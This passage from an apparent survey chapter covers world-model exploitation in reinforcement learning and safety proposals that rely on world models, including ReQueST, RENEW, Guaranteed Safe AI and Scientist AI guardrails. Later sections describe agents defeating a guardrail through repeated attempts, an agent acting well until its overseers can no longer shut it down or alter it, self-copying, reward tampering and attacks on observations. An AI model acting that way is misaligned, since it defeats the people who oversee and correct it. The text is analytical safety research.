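The proof is easiest for an agent that can choose at random, at the start of an episode, which of two policies to follow. If no policy is best both in the model and in reality, then the best policy in the model and the best in reality form a reversed pair. The same argument applies if no policy is worst in both. Now suppose the model has the best and worst policies right, but places a third policy 70 percent of the way from worst to best when it really lies 60 percent of the way. The agent could instead follow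 the best policy with a probability of 65 percent and the worst one otherwise. This mixture lies 65 percent of the way from worst to best in both the model and reality, so it is worse than the third policy in the model but better in reality.

Most agents choose each action with a fixed probability in each state instead of tossing such a coin, and averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not average their returns. Skalse and colleagues solved this problem for reward hacking by using the fact that a policy's return is linear in the reward. The return is not linear in the transition probabilities, so their proof does not apply to world models.

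Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare gradients instead. The gradient of the return at a given policy lists how fast the return changes with each action probability. The predicted return and the real return each have a gradient, and these can be related in three ways:

- *Opposite directions.* A small step that raises the predicted return lowers the real one, so the policies before and after the step form a reversed pair.
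- *An angle between them.* Some step still raises one return and lowers the other. Suppose the real gradient is (1, 0) and the predicted gradient is (0.99, 0.14), an angle of about 8 degrees. A small step in the direction (0.1, −1) raises the real return at a rate of 0.1 and lowers the predicted return at a rate of 0.04.
- *The same direction throughout the region.* No small step reveals a reversal, but in this case the two rankings must be identical, which contradicts the theorem's assumption.

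In the last case, the gradients are aligned throughout the region. The return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its values in a small region determine it everywhere. The gradients are therefore aligned at all policies that give every action some probability. Any two of these policies with the same predicted return can be joined by a path along which the predicted return stays constant. The real return also stays constant along this path, because its gradient points the same way. The real return therefore depends only on the predicted return and rises with it, so both returns rank the policies in the same order.

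### Which agents the theorem covers

Reversed pairs also occur among the kinds of policies that training could produce. The theorem applies to the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return, which contains an open subset because a small enough change in the action probabilities changes the return very little. The set of nearly deterministic policies also contains an open subset, so the theorem applies to policies that, for example, take their most probable action at least 99 percent of the time in every state.

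A reversed pair does little harm when the policies are all near-optimal. If every policy in the set has a real return within 0.01 of the best, choosing the worse of the pair lowers the agent's return by at most 0.01.

The theorem may not apply to a large neural network. A network with a million weights cannot adjust its action probabilities independently in a billion states, so its policies do not fill any open region. Bhamidipaty and colleagues illustrate their definitions with an even more restricted set of policies, in which the agent takes the first of two actions with the same probability in every state. One wrong model, in which the agent jumps to a random state 30 percent of the time, ranked all these policies correctly, but two other wrong models reversed some of the rankings.

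The gradient comparison also applies to a network's weights. To avoid a reversed pair, the gradients of the predicted and real returns would have to point in the same direction at every setting of the weights, which is unlikely when the model has errors.

The theorem does not apply if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, such as all deterministic ones. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list always allows some proxy whose ranking of the policies differs from the true reward's only in ties. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a condition that the proof had missed, which excludes only degenerate lists. They also show that world models have no such guarantee. In their counterexample, one policy earns a reward at every step, another never earns one, and a third earns one in only one of two states. Every possible model ranks these three correctly, so no model's ranking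 differs from the true one only in ties.

The agent in that example is perfectly safe. The example shows that a useful simplified model is not guaranteed to exist, but it does not show that finite lists of policies are dangerous. Some finite lists are dangerous, however. For instance, the machine's two fixed settings form a list of two policies, and the model reverses their order. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which conditions would make a finite list safe.

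### Rewriting exploitation as reward hacking

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also prove that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. They keep the real transitions and construct a wrong reward that reverses the ranking of the same two policies. For each state and action, this reward is the number of times the worse policy visits that pair minus the number of times the better policy does, with later visits discounted by γ.

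With setting A, the machine works for about 100 discounted steps. With setting B, it works for about 50 and is broken for about 50. The constructed reward is therefore −100 for each step on A and 50 for each step on B, whether or not the machine still works. An agent trained on this reward would choose B, even with a perfect model.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the construction uses the wrong model only to pick the pair of policies, and it works for any two policies with different real returns. The true reward with its sign reversed would also serve as the constructed reward. The constructed reward need not match the model's ranking of any other policies, so it reproduces a single mistake rather than the model's overall behaviour.

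The reverse translation, from an error in the reward to an error in the transition model, is not always possible. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 each time it presses a green button, whatever state it is in, and chooses between always pressing green and always pressing red. A proxy that rewards the red button instead reverses the ranking of these two policies, but no error in the transition model can, because each policy earns the same reward whatever states its presses lead to.

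### The tight simulation lemma

Small reversals may not matter in practice, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a graded version. A model is ε-exploitable if it reverses the ranking of two policies whose returns differ by more than ε both in the model and in reality. They use the tight version of the simulation lemma to find out when a model cannot be ε-exploitable.

As before, let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The classical lemma limits the error in predicted return to γδ/(1−γ)². In effect, it assumes that the model misplaces a new share δ at every step, even if earlier errors have already misplaced most of the probability. With δ = 0.01, this adds up to 200 percent after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track the share still in the right place, which shrinks by at most a factor of 1 − δ per step. This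 gives the limit

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)).

The table compares the two limits at γ = 0.99, where the highest possible return is 100.

| Error δ | Classical limit | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The two limits are almost the same when errors are small, but only the tight limit stays below the highest possible return when errors are large. The tight limit cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the machine reaches it exactly. The second term of the tight limit is the return of a machine that breaks with probability δ at each step, which has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−δ).

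The lemma also covers errors in the reward, which affect the predicted return less than transition errors of the same size. If the reward is off by at most 0.001 at each step and the transitions are right, the predicted return is off by at most 0.1 at γ = 0.99. For a transition error of 0.001, the bound is 9.0, because a transition error also affects later rewards.

### The safe horizon

Suppose a model reverses two policies by more than ε both in its predictions and in reality. It must then underrate the better policy and overrate the worse one by a total of more than 2ε, so at least one of these errors exceeds ε. If the tight limit is no higher than ε, this cannot happen. Setting the limit equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) gives what Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the safe horizon:

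H = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the effective horizon is at most H, no pair of policies is reversed by more than ε. For ε = 1, the largest reward in one step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The last column of the table shows the result when the tolerance is instead a tenth of the highest possible return, which grows with the horizon.

| Error δ | Safe horizon in steps, ε = 1 | Safe horizon in steps, ε = a tenth of the highest return |
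|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | about 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

The possible error grows roughly with the square of the planning horizon, so if the tolerated error is fixed, a model that is 100 times more accurate allows planning only about 10 times further ahead. If the tolerated error instead grows in proportion to the horizon, the safe horizon grows almost in proportion to the model's accuracy.

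The safe horizon concerns the discount factor, not the length of simulated rollouts. For example, DreamerV3's effective horizon is longer than its 16-step rollouts because its critic estimates rewards beyond them.

The agent can lose more than ε even within the safe horizon. Suppose the machine's true risk of breaking is 0 on setting A and 2 percent on setting B, but the model puts both at 1 percent. At an effective horizon of 11, A is worth 11 and B about 9.2. The model predicts 10 for both, so the agent may choose B and lose 1.8. The definition of exploitation does not count this case because it is a false tie, not a reversed pair. The loss can be up to 2ε, twice the limit for a single policy, as in the classical lemma.

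### Planning less far when data are scarce

If the model is too inaccurate for the task's horizon, the agent can plan with a smaller γ than the one that defines its real goal. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that this can improve the policy as well as save computation.

One explanation for the gain from lowering the discount factor γ is that it protects against overfitting. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward, so the estimated transitions cannot affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal under some transition model. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and at least 256 of them could be optimal when γ is large enough. With more candidates, model errors are more likely to make a poor policy look best, as in the optimizer's curse.

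Jiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the agent's loss that has two parts. The first comes from model error and shrinks as the agent collects more data or plans fewer steps ahead. The second comes from ignoring later rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second part equals the true effective horizon minus the planning horizon, so an agent with a true horizon of 100 steps that plans only 33 steps ahead may lose up to 67 units of reward from this part alone.

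They tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a true γ of 0.99. The agent estimated its model from 5 to 50 short random trajectories. On average, the best γ for planning was well below 0.99, and it rose with more data. The agent could also choose γ without knowing the true model, by building models from separate parts of its data and testing each policy in a model it was not trained in. This came close to the best fixed choice for every amount of data.

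A shorter horizon helps less when the error is systematic. An agent that plans 11 steps ahead with the swapped settings still chooses B. Over those 11 steps, A is worth 11 and B is worth 10, so the agent loses only 1 and is within the safe horizon for ε = 1. But if the real goal has γ = 0.99, the same choice still loses half the return. In the random problems, by contrast, scarce data produced errors with no consistent direction, and a shorter horizon kept the agent from exploiting them.

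### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it. In the gradient example, an agent that follows the predicted gradient raises its real return almost as fast as possible, because the two gradients are only 8 degrees apart. The harmful step lies in a different direction. Following the predicted gradient lowers the real return only when the angle between the gradients exceeds 90 degrees. This can happen later in training, when the easy improvements are gone and the policy has reached states where the model is poor. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

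The optimizer's curse and the experiments are the evidence that training does find reversals. For example, the Doom controller learned movements that made fireballs vanish in its model but not in the real game.

The theorem also does not give the size of the loss. For their illustration, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found two exploitable models by random search and calculated the largest reversal for each at γ = 0.9. The reversals were 0.66 and 4.35 on a scale of 10, while the tight lemma's upper bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. The model with the larger transition error caused the smaller reversal, so δ is a poor guide to how much harm a particular model will do.

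In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for a related limit that treats transition and reward errors separately. The limit held on all 525 small test problems, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual error in return. A designer who relied on such limits would often reject a model that works well.

The designer cannot compute the safe horizon for a large model, because the horizon depends on the same worst-case error δ as the simulation lemma. The proofs also cover only finite problems in which the agent observes the full state, so they do not directly apply to a robot with continuous joint angles or an agent that sees only part of the scene.

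A less strict definition might separate harmful cases from trivial ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts reward hacking only when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that related measures could refine their own definition. For world models, exploitation would then mean that the agent earns less real reward after practising in the model than it did before. The machine example would still count if the base policy used both settings equally, since that policy earns about 67 and always using B earns only 50. Dreamer 4's practice in imagination would not count, at least for making an iron pickaxe, because its real success rate rose.

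### A correct reward is not enough

The theorem shows that giving an agent the right goal, which is the aim of much of the work on AI alignment, is not sufficient when the agent plans or trains in a learned model. The machine's reward is exactly what the owner wants, but the agent still chooses the setting that breaks the machine. Someone who saw only the agent's behaviour could not tell whether the reward or the model was wrong.

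In either case, a low measured error is only limited evidence that the policy will do well. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned reward can be accurate on its training data and still produce a bad policy. This happens mainly because training moves the policy away from those data, which also makes world models fail. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict the available policies or limit how hard the agent optimises, and should validate the trained policy before using it. The same measures protect against model errors. For example, Dreamer 4 penalises the policy for departing from human play.

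The two faults differ most in how they are discovered. A world model predicts things that the agent can observe. If the model predicts that setting B never breaks the machine, but it does, the data contain the mismatch, and retraining can correct it, sometimes with little new data. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports adapting a video-based world model to entirely new environments with as few as 50 real trajectories, which the agent collected where the model was likely to be wrong.

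A wrong reward produces no such mismatch. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot cleans the attic and receives the reward it expected, and a thousand more days of cleaning would only confirm its policy. Timor and colleagues prove a version of this for policy gradient methods. The squared error of the estimated gradient is the sum of a variance, which is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts, and the square of any bias from the reward, which more rollouts do not reduce. To correct a wrong reward, the agent needs a different kind of information, such as a person's judgement that the kitchen is still dirty.

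A learned reward can still be easier to fit than a world model. In a synthetic test by Timor and colleagues, ten times as much data cut the squared error of the learned reward, which is one number, to about a ninth, but cut that of the predicted next state, which is many numbers, by only about a fifth. The reward examples in this test were correct, however. If people systematically mislabel outcomes, more of their labels will teach the agent the same mistake. People's judgements may also help to correct the model's transitions. *RENEW* (2026) attempts this by using preferences to repair exploited world models.

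Model errors are also an advantage only if the agent can try its policy and continue afterwards. The advantage disappears with a fixed dataset, and with pessimistic errors like the one that hid the shortcut in Sutton's maze. Trying a policy can also do irreversible damage. The agent must run the machine on setting B for about 300 steps to have a 95 percent chance of discovering that B is dangerous, and it discovers this by breaking the machine. A factory with a hundred cheap machines can learn from the first breakdown and switch the others to A. If there is only one machine, the agent can correct its model but has no working machine left to use it on.

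## Safety proposals that depend on a world model

The owner of the only machine wants the agent to learn that setting B is dangerous without breaking the machine. An agent with a good enough world model could learn this by simulating setting B. Some safety researchers want AI systems to have an explicit world model for this reason, and because a person or a program could then examine a plan's predicted results before the agent acts on it. Designers could also keep a system's knowledge separate from its goals and inspect or change each on its own, much as Sutton's agent could keep its map of the maze when the goal moved.

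Model errors matter more when safety depends on the model. A policy that exploits an error in an Atari model scores few points in the real game, but the same kind of error could lead a person to approve a dangerous plan or a program to certify it. Almost any imperfect model can rank some policies in the wrong order, so each proposal needs a reason to expect that its model is right about the relevant dangers.

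### Judging imagined behaviour

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns that a cliff is dangerous by going over it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed ReQueST, a method in which people judge behaviour that the agent has only imagined. It works as follows:

1. The agent trains a world model on recorded experience.
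2. It searches the model for imagined rollouts that would be useful to ask about.
3. A person labels what happens in them as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The agent trains a reward model, a set of networks that predict these labels, and returns to step 2.
5. Once the reward model is good enough, the agent plans with both models and acts in the real environment.

The search in step 2 looks for four kinds of rollout: those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, those on which the reward networks disagree most, and those least like earlier queries. Rollouts with a high predicted reward expose reward hacking early. If the reward model overrates a useless trick, the search finds it, the person gives it a low rating, and the agent never tries it in reality.

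Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game, with programs in place of human users. In the navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise 100 percent of the unsafe states. But the researchers had programmed that task's dynamics by hand, so the result does not show that a learned world model is good enough. ReQueST outperformed simpler methods only when the agent started from different kinds of state in testing than in training.

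*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with real people and a learned model. The agent sees a three-dimensional arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one of which is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to avoid the edge, and produced about 10 million frames for the world model. Judging imagined behaviour took only 10 more hours. A contractor watched short imagined clips and drew a curve showing how good each moment was, rather than choosing labels. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and went below zero near the edge.

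The agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average. A model-free agent ate all three, but even in the easiest arena it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes during exploration. The trained agent itself made very few errors.

In another version of the arena, the model-free agent's reward depended on the distance between two movable blocks. The agent kept its reward high by pushing the blocks apart, and it barely ate any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because its reward came from the judgements of people who had marked down contact with the blocks.

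### What people have to see

ReQueST works only if the imagined rollouts show the danger. A biased video generator can show a cup rising with a gripper that missed it. If a world model similarly shows the agent walking safely over the edge, a person may approve the behaviour that the method is meant to prevent.

An agent can sometimes learn to avoid an accident that its world model was never trained to predict. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe event, trained a new world model and collected new human judgements. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, although its model had been trained without any examples of falls. People had given low ratings to the approach to the edge, so the model only had to predict the approach accurately.

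This approach does not help when there is no warning of the danger. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until its gripper opens. Rahtz and colleagues suggest training the world model on plastic cups and hoping it generalises. They also point out that people must be able to recognise unsafe states, and that future AI systems may interfere with their own controls in ways people cannot recognise.

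The planner in this experiment was also weak. It compared 128 random action sequences and carried out the first half of the best one. With a more thorough search, the agent would probably eat more apples, but the planner would also be more likely to exploit errors in the world model or the reward model. The low accident rate therefore may not carry over to a stronger planner.

### Asking which rollout looks real

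ReQueST uses people's judgements to correct the reward and leaves the world model unchanged. *RENEW*, by Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, uses people's judgements to correct the world model. Suppose a model of a maze wrongly lets an agent take a shortcut through a wall. Someone asked which of two rollouts is better may choose the one with the shortcut because it reaches the goal sooner, but will reject it if asked which is more realistic.

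In the experiments, each rollout is a single step. If the model gives the two steps probabilities p₁ and p₂, the method predicts that a person will find the first more realistic with probability

p₁/(p₁ + p₂).

For example, if the model gives the step through the wall a probability of 0.6 and the bump against the wall a probability of 0.3, it predicts that the person will choose the bump only a third of the time. When the person chooses the bump, training raises the bump's probability relative to that of the step through the wall.

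One such answer gives the model very little information, because it shows which of two guesses is better but not what the correct prediction is. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues started from an untrained model and chose states at random, they needed about a million labels to match or beat a model trained on 1,000 ordinary transitions. They therefore recommend the method for repairing a model that is already mostly right. RENEW mainly requests labels for states where the predictions of an ensemble of models disagree, since a policy is most likely to exploit the model there.

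In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 labels chosen by RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, while the same number of labels for random states raised it to 93.2 percent. The gap was smaller in mazes of 20 by 20 cells, where RENEW reached 94.9 percent and random choice 93.2 percent. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, RENEW improved the model and random choice made it worse. But random choice worked better in some settings of two small control tasks with continuous states, probably because disagreement was a less reliable sign of error there.

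The labels in all these experiments came from a program that compared each imagined step with the true one. A program that knows the true next state could supply it instead, which would teach the model more. The method is useful only if people can give the labels when nobody can collect the transitions, and the paper did not test this. People easily notice a robot passing through a wall, but may not notice a gripper closing a few millimetres too far to the left. Such small errors matter a great deal for robots trained in video models.

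Bhamidipaty and colleagues did not train a policy in the repaired models, so it is unknown whether the repair reduces exploitation of model errors. A 10-by-10 maze has up to 400 combinations of cell and move, so a model that is 97.2 percent accurate can get about 11 wrong. If one of these errors allows a move through a wall on the way to the goal, a planner will still use it.

### Guarantees relative to a model

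People cannot watch every rollout of a system that acts thousands of times an hour. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to replace their judgement with proof. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

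Some safety proposals depend on a world model because testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

The proof covers the real world only as far as the world model does. If an agent's model swaps the machine's two settings, a verifier can correctly prove that setting B never breaks the machine in the model, and the machine will still break. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for allowing for such errors. If a plan provably meets the specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, then the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least

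(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A robot that receives 20 commands per second takes 72,000 steps in an hour. For this rule to give 99 percent safety over that hour, the model may be wrong at most about once in 7 million steps. To confirm this error rate with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 300 hours of operation without a model error. Even then, the test would cover only the states the robot had visited.

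Dalrymple and colleagues want more from a world model than low average error. They rank ways of building one from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, like most neural world models in this field. At level 3, experts audit a causal model. At level 4, someone proves that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

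People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing their possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check every one. A proof about a car would then hold whether a pedestrian waits, walks or runs, and the model would not have to predict which. However, if the list includes everything a pedestrian could physically do, the car has to be so cautious that it crawls past everyone on the pavement. Designers can shorten the list, but the proof then no longer covers the behaviours they removed.

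The framework also allows for a model that fails during operation. A monitor checks observations against the model's assumptions, and if those no longer hold, a simpler backup system takes over, with its own proof that assumes less about the world. This works for a car that can stop at the roadside, but not when the first sign of a model error is the harm itself, as with a drug that turns out to be toxic.

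### The dispute over the model

The engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the framework still requires someone to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules, and that accurate data about the real world would be hard to obtain even if they did. Dickson concludes that strong guarantees against the major threats from AI are very unlikely in the near term.

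Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to people who prefer testing, since they also assume that their tests resemble real use, but it does not show that a world model's assumptions are true.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate world models must then be possible. But a safety proof has to cover every course of events that could occur, whereas a harmful plan needs only one that works. The dangerous system's model might also be a huge neural network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when a model has to include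 human behaviour.

They agree with Dickson on one point, that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one of the framework's defenders calls Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's objections the two most substantive on record.

### From gatekeepers to firewalls

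The largest attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped a successful demonstration would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

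By 2026 the programme had changed course. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) reports that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also moved £18 million set aside for training specialised AI models into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple, who founded the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he no longer saw much value in a separate team to train models for this work.

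The programme now starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier US military programme, HACMS, showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with people aboard.

Software also suits the approach because its world model can be almost exact. For a program that translates code from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues need to model only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

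Even a world model used for formal verification can be wrong. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the contents of the next row. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't rule out this attack. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest extending the proofs down to the chips and sensors, which makes the world model larger and adds physical assumptions that have to be correct.

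Ammann expects AI agents to do more of the proving, leaving people to check the specifications and assumptions. For subjects such as climate and epidemics, where the causes are uncertain, she suggests that verification may have to show that a model is consistent rather than correct. The programme ends in late 2027. Because it changed course, its first results will come from areas where the world model is easiest to get right, though the change does not refute the original idea.

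### Many explanations instead of one

PILCO averaged over many possible models instead of relying on one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" based on a similar approach. The system would explain observations and answer questions but would have no goals of its own and take no actions.

The proposed Scientist AI has a world model, which generates explanations of the data and judges how probable each one is, and a separate inference machine, which uses these explanations to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The separation is useful because knowing the rules of a system is different from working out what follows from them. The rules of chess fit on a page, but finding the best move can take enormous computation. Engineers can give the inference machine more computing time without changing the world model.

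One use is as a guardrail for another AI. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks it if the estimate is too high. Suppose an agent proposes a cheaper way of treating a city's water, and two explanations fit the existing data. The first has a probability of 90 percent and predicts harm with a probability of 0.1 percent. The second has a probability of 10 percent and predicts harm with a probability of 50 percent. The average is

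0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.051.

With a limit of 1 percent, the guardrail blocks the plan. A system that used only the more probable explanation would have allowed it.

The calculation depends on including the true explanation among those it averages. If that explanation is missing and all the others predict that the treatment is harmless, the guardrail confidently approves it. An ensemble fails in the same way when its members share an error. Weighing every possible explanation exactly would take far too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues, who describe an earlier version of the approach, expect neural networks to approximate the right probabilities more closely with more training. They also want the explanations to be readable by people, so that an expert can notice when one is missing.

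A guardrail also has to withstand repeated attempts to get past it. If it wrongly passes 1 percent of harmful plans, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 100 harmful plans has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. An agent that can learn what the guardrail accepts will need fewer attempts. Even a guardrail with no goals can be exploited in this way, because the agent searches for its errors. Bengio and colleagues' paper sets out a research plan but does not test a complete system of this kind.

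### Constraints on predicted states

Yann LeCun wants an agent that has goals but plans under fixed constraints, and he described its design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The agent turns its observations into an internal state and plans from that state by model predictive control. A cost module scores the predicted states using a fixed part, which the designers write, and a trainable critic, which estimates costs further in the future.

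In later talks, LeCun has argued that designers can make such an agent safe by adding guardrails, conditions that every plan has to meet. For example, a kitchen robot might have to keep a knife at least half a metre from any person. A language model learns from examples to avoid harmful answers and may fail on an unusual request. LeCun's planner would instead check the condition for each new plan, however unusual the request.

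But the planner checks the predicted distance, not the real one. Suppose the prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and the fastest route passes close to a person. A planner that minimises time will choose a route with a predicted distance of exactly half a metre, so the real distance will be too small about half the time. To reduce this to 1 percent, the planner must require a predicted distance of about 97 centimetres. Even that may not be enough if the planner compares many routes, because of the optimizer's curse.

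Frequent replanning reduces the problem, especially for dangers that develop slowly. But it cannot undo a cut, and it does not help if the robot's internal state leaves out the danger.

Such omissions are a particular concern in LeCun's design because its world model predicts an abstract representation instead of the next image. This lets the model ignore details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of leaves, but the representation has to keep everything that a guardrail might need. If it omits a small child's hand at the edge of the table, the planner finds no violation. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, considers models of this general kind the hardest to make safe, because their errors pass into decisions without any intermediate step that a person can read.

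### What the agent wants

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that future AI may well resemble MuZero more than a language model, but that a good world model will not make it safe. He argued against LeCun's plan on these grounds, and in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) he argued against a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, the inventor of Dyna. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn mostly from their own experience. A neural network would turn measurements into a reward suited to each user. For someone who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count.

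Part of Byrnes's objection concerns the reward. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. A better world model would not discourage this, because it would correctly predict that the step count goes up.

An agent cannot observe the real reward for an untried plan before acting, so it relies on its critic to judge the plan. Training brings the critic's estimates close to the real reward in familiar situations, but an inventive plan leads to unfamiliar ones, where the estimates may be wrong. If the agent carries out a plan that the critic has overrated, the real reward corrects the critic for next time. That correction comes too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer or change its own reward.

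Byrnes illustrates the difference between knowing and wanting with a man in a queue for ice cream. An observer learns that the queue leads to ice cream and that the man wants some, but this gives the observer a reason to join only if they already like ice cream. Similarly, an agent that learns a great deal about people can predict what they want without caring whether they get it. Most people do care about others, which Byrnes attributes to something in the brain's reward system that nobody yet understands well enough to copy.

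He also warns that better prediction can make the problem worse. Programmers now train an agent, watch what it does and change the reward if they dislike the result. An agent that plans well enough could predict that they will switch it off or alter it, and behave well until they can no longer do either.

Byrnes's argument is about future systems, and he offers no experiments to support it. His strongest conclusion is that a powerful agent of this type that seems kind is almost certainly pretending, unless someone invents a better reward. He does not extend this to today's language models, because they take much of their behaviour from human text. Many agents trained in world models now also begin by imitating people, including Dreamer 4 and most of the robots that practise in generated video. His argument therefore applies less directly to them, though it is an open question how much of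 the imitated behaviour would survive long reinforcement learning.

The Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, while Guaranteed Safe AI treats the agent as untrusted and applies the same check whatever its goals are. Applying the same check is an advantage if the world model is right. If the model is wrong, an agent with the wrong goals has a reason to look for plans that pass the check and still serve those goals, so it is more likely to find the model's errors than an agent that would find them only by chance.

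### Which risks have experiments behind them

Parmar's 2026 review argues, much as Byrnes does, that agents with world models are better at reward hacking and at deceiving their overseers because they can simulate the results of their own actions. It also argues that people will trust a model's detailed predictions too much. The review bases these claims on reasoning and on earlier work about other systems, and does not test them. Its four scenarios, which include a driving model under attack and a robot that hacks its reward, are hypothetical.

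The review's own experiments cover a narrower danger, in which an attacker slightly alters what the agent observes so that the world model's later predictions also go wrong. Parmar found that a small recurrent world model amplified the effect of such an attack by a factor of 2.26. Further training on attacked inputs reduced the effect by 59.5 percent. In a model with random codes, built to resemble Dreamer's, the amplification factor was only 0.65, so the weakness depends on the design. The attack also changed the actions of a trained DreamerV3 model, which shows that it can affect a real agent but not that it causes serious harm.
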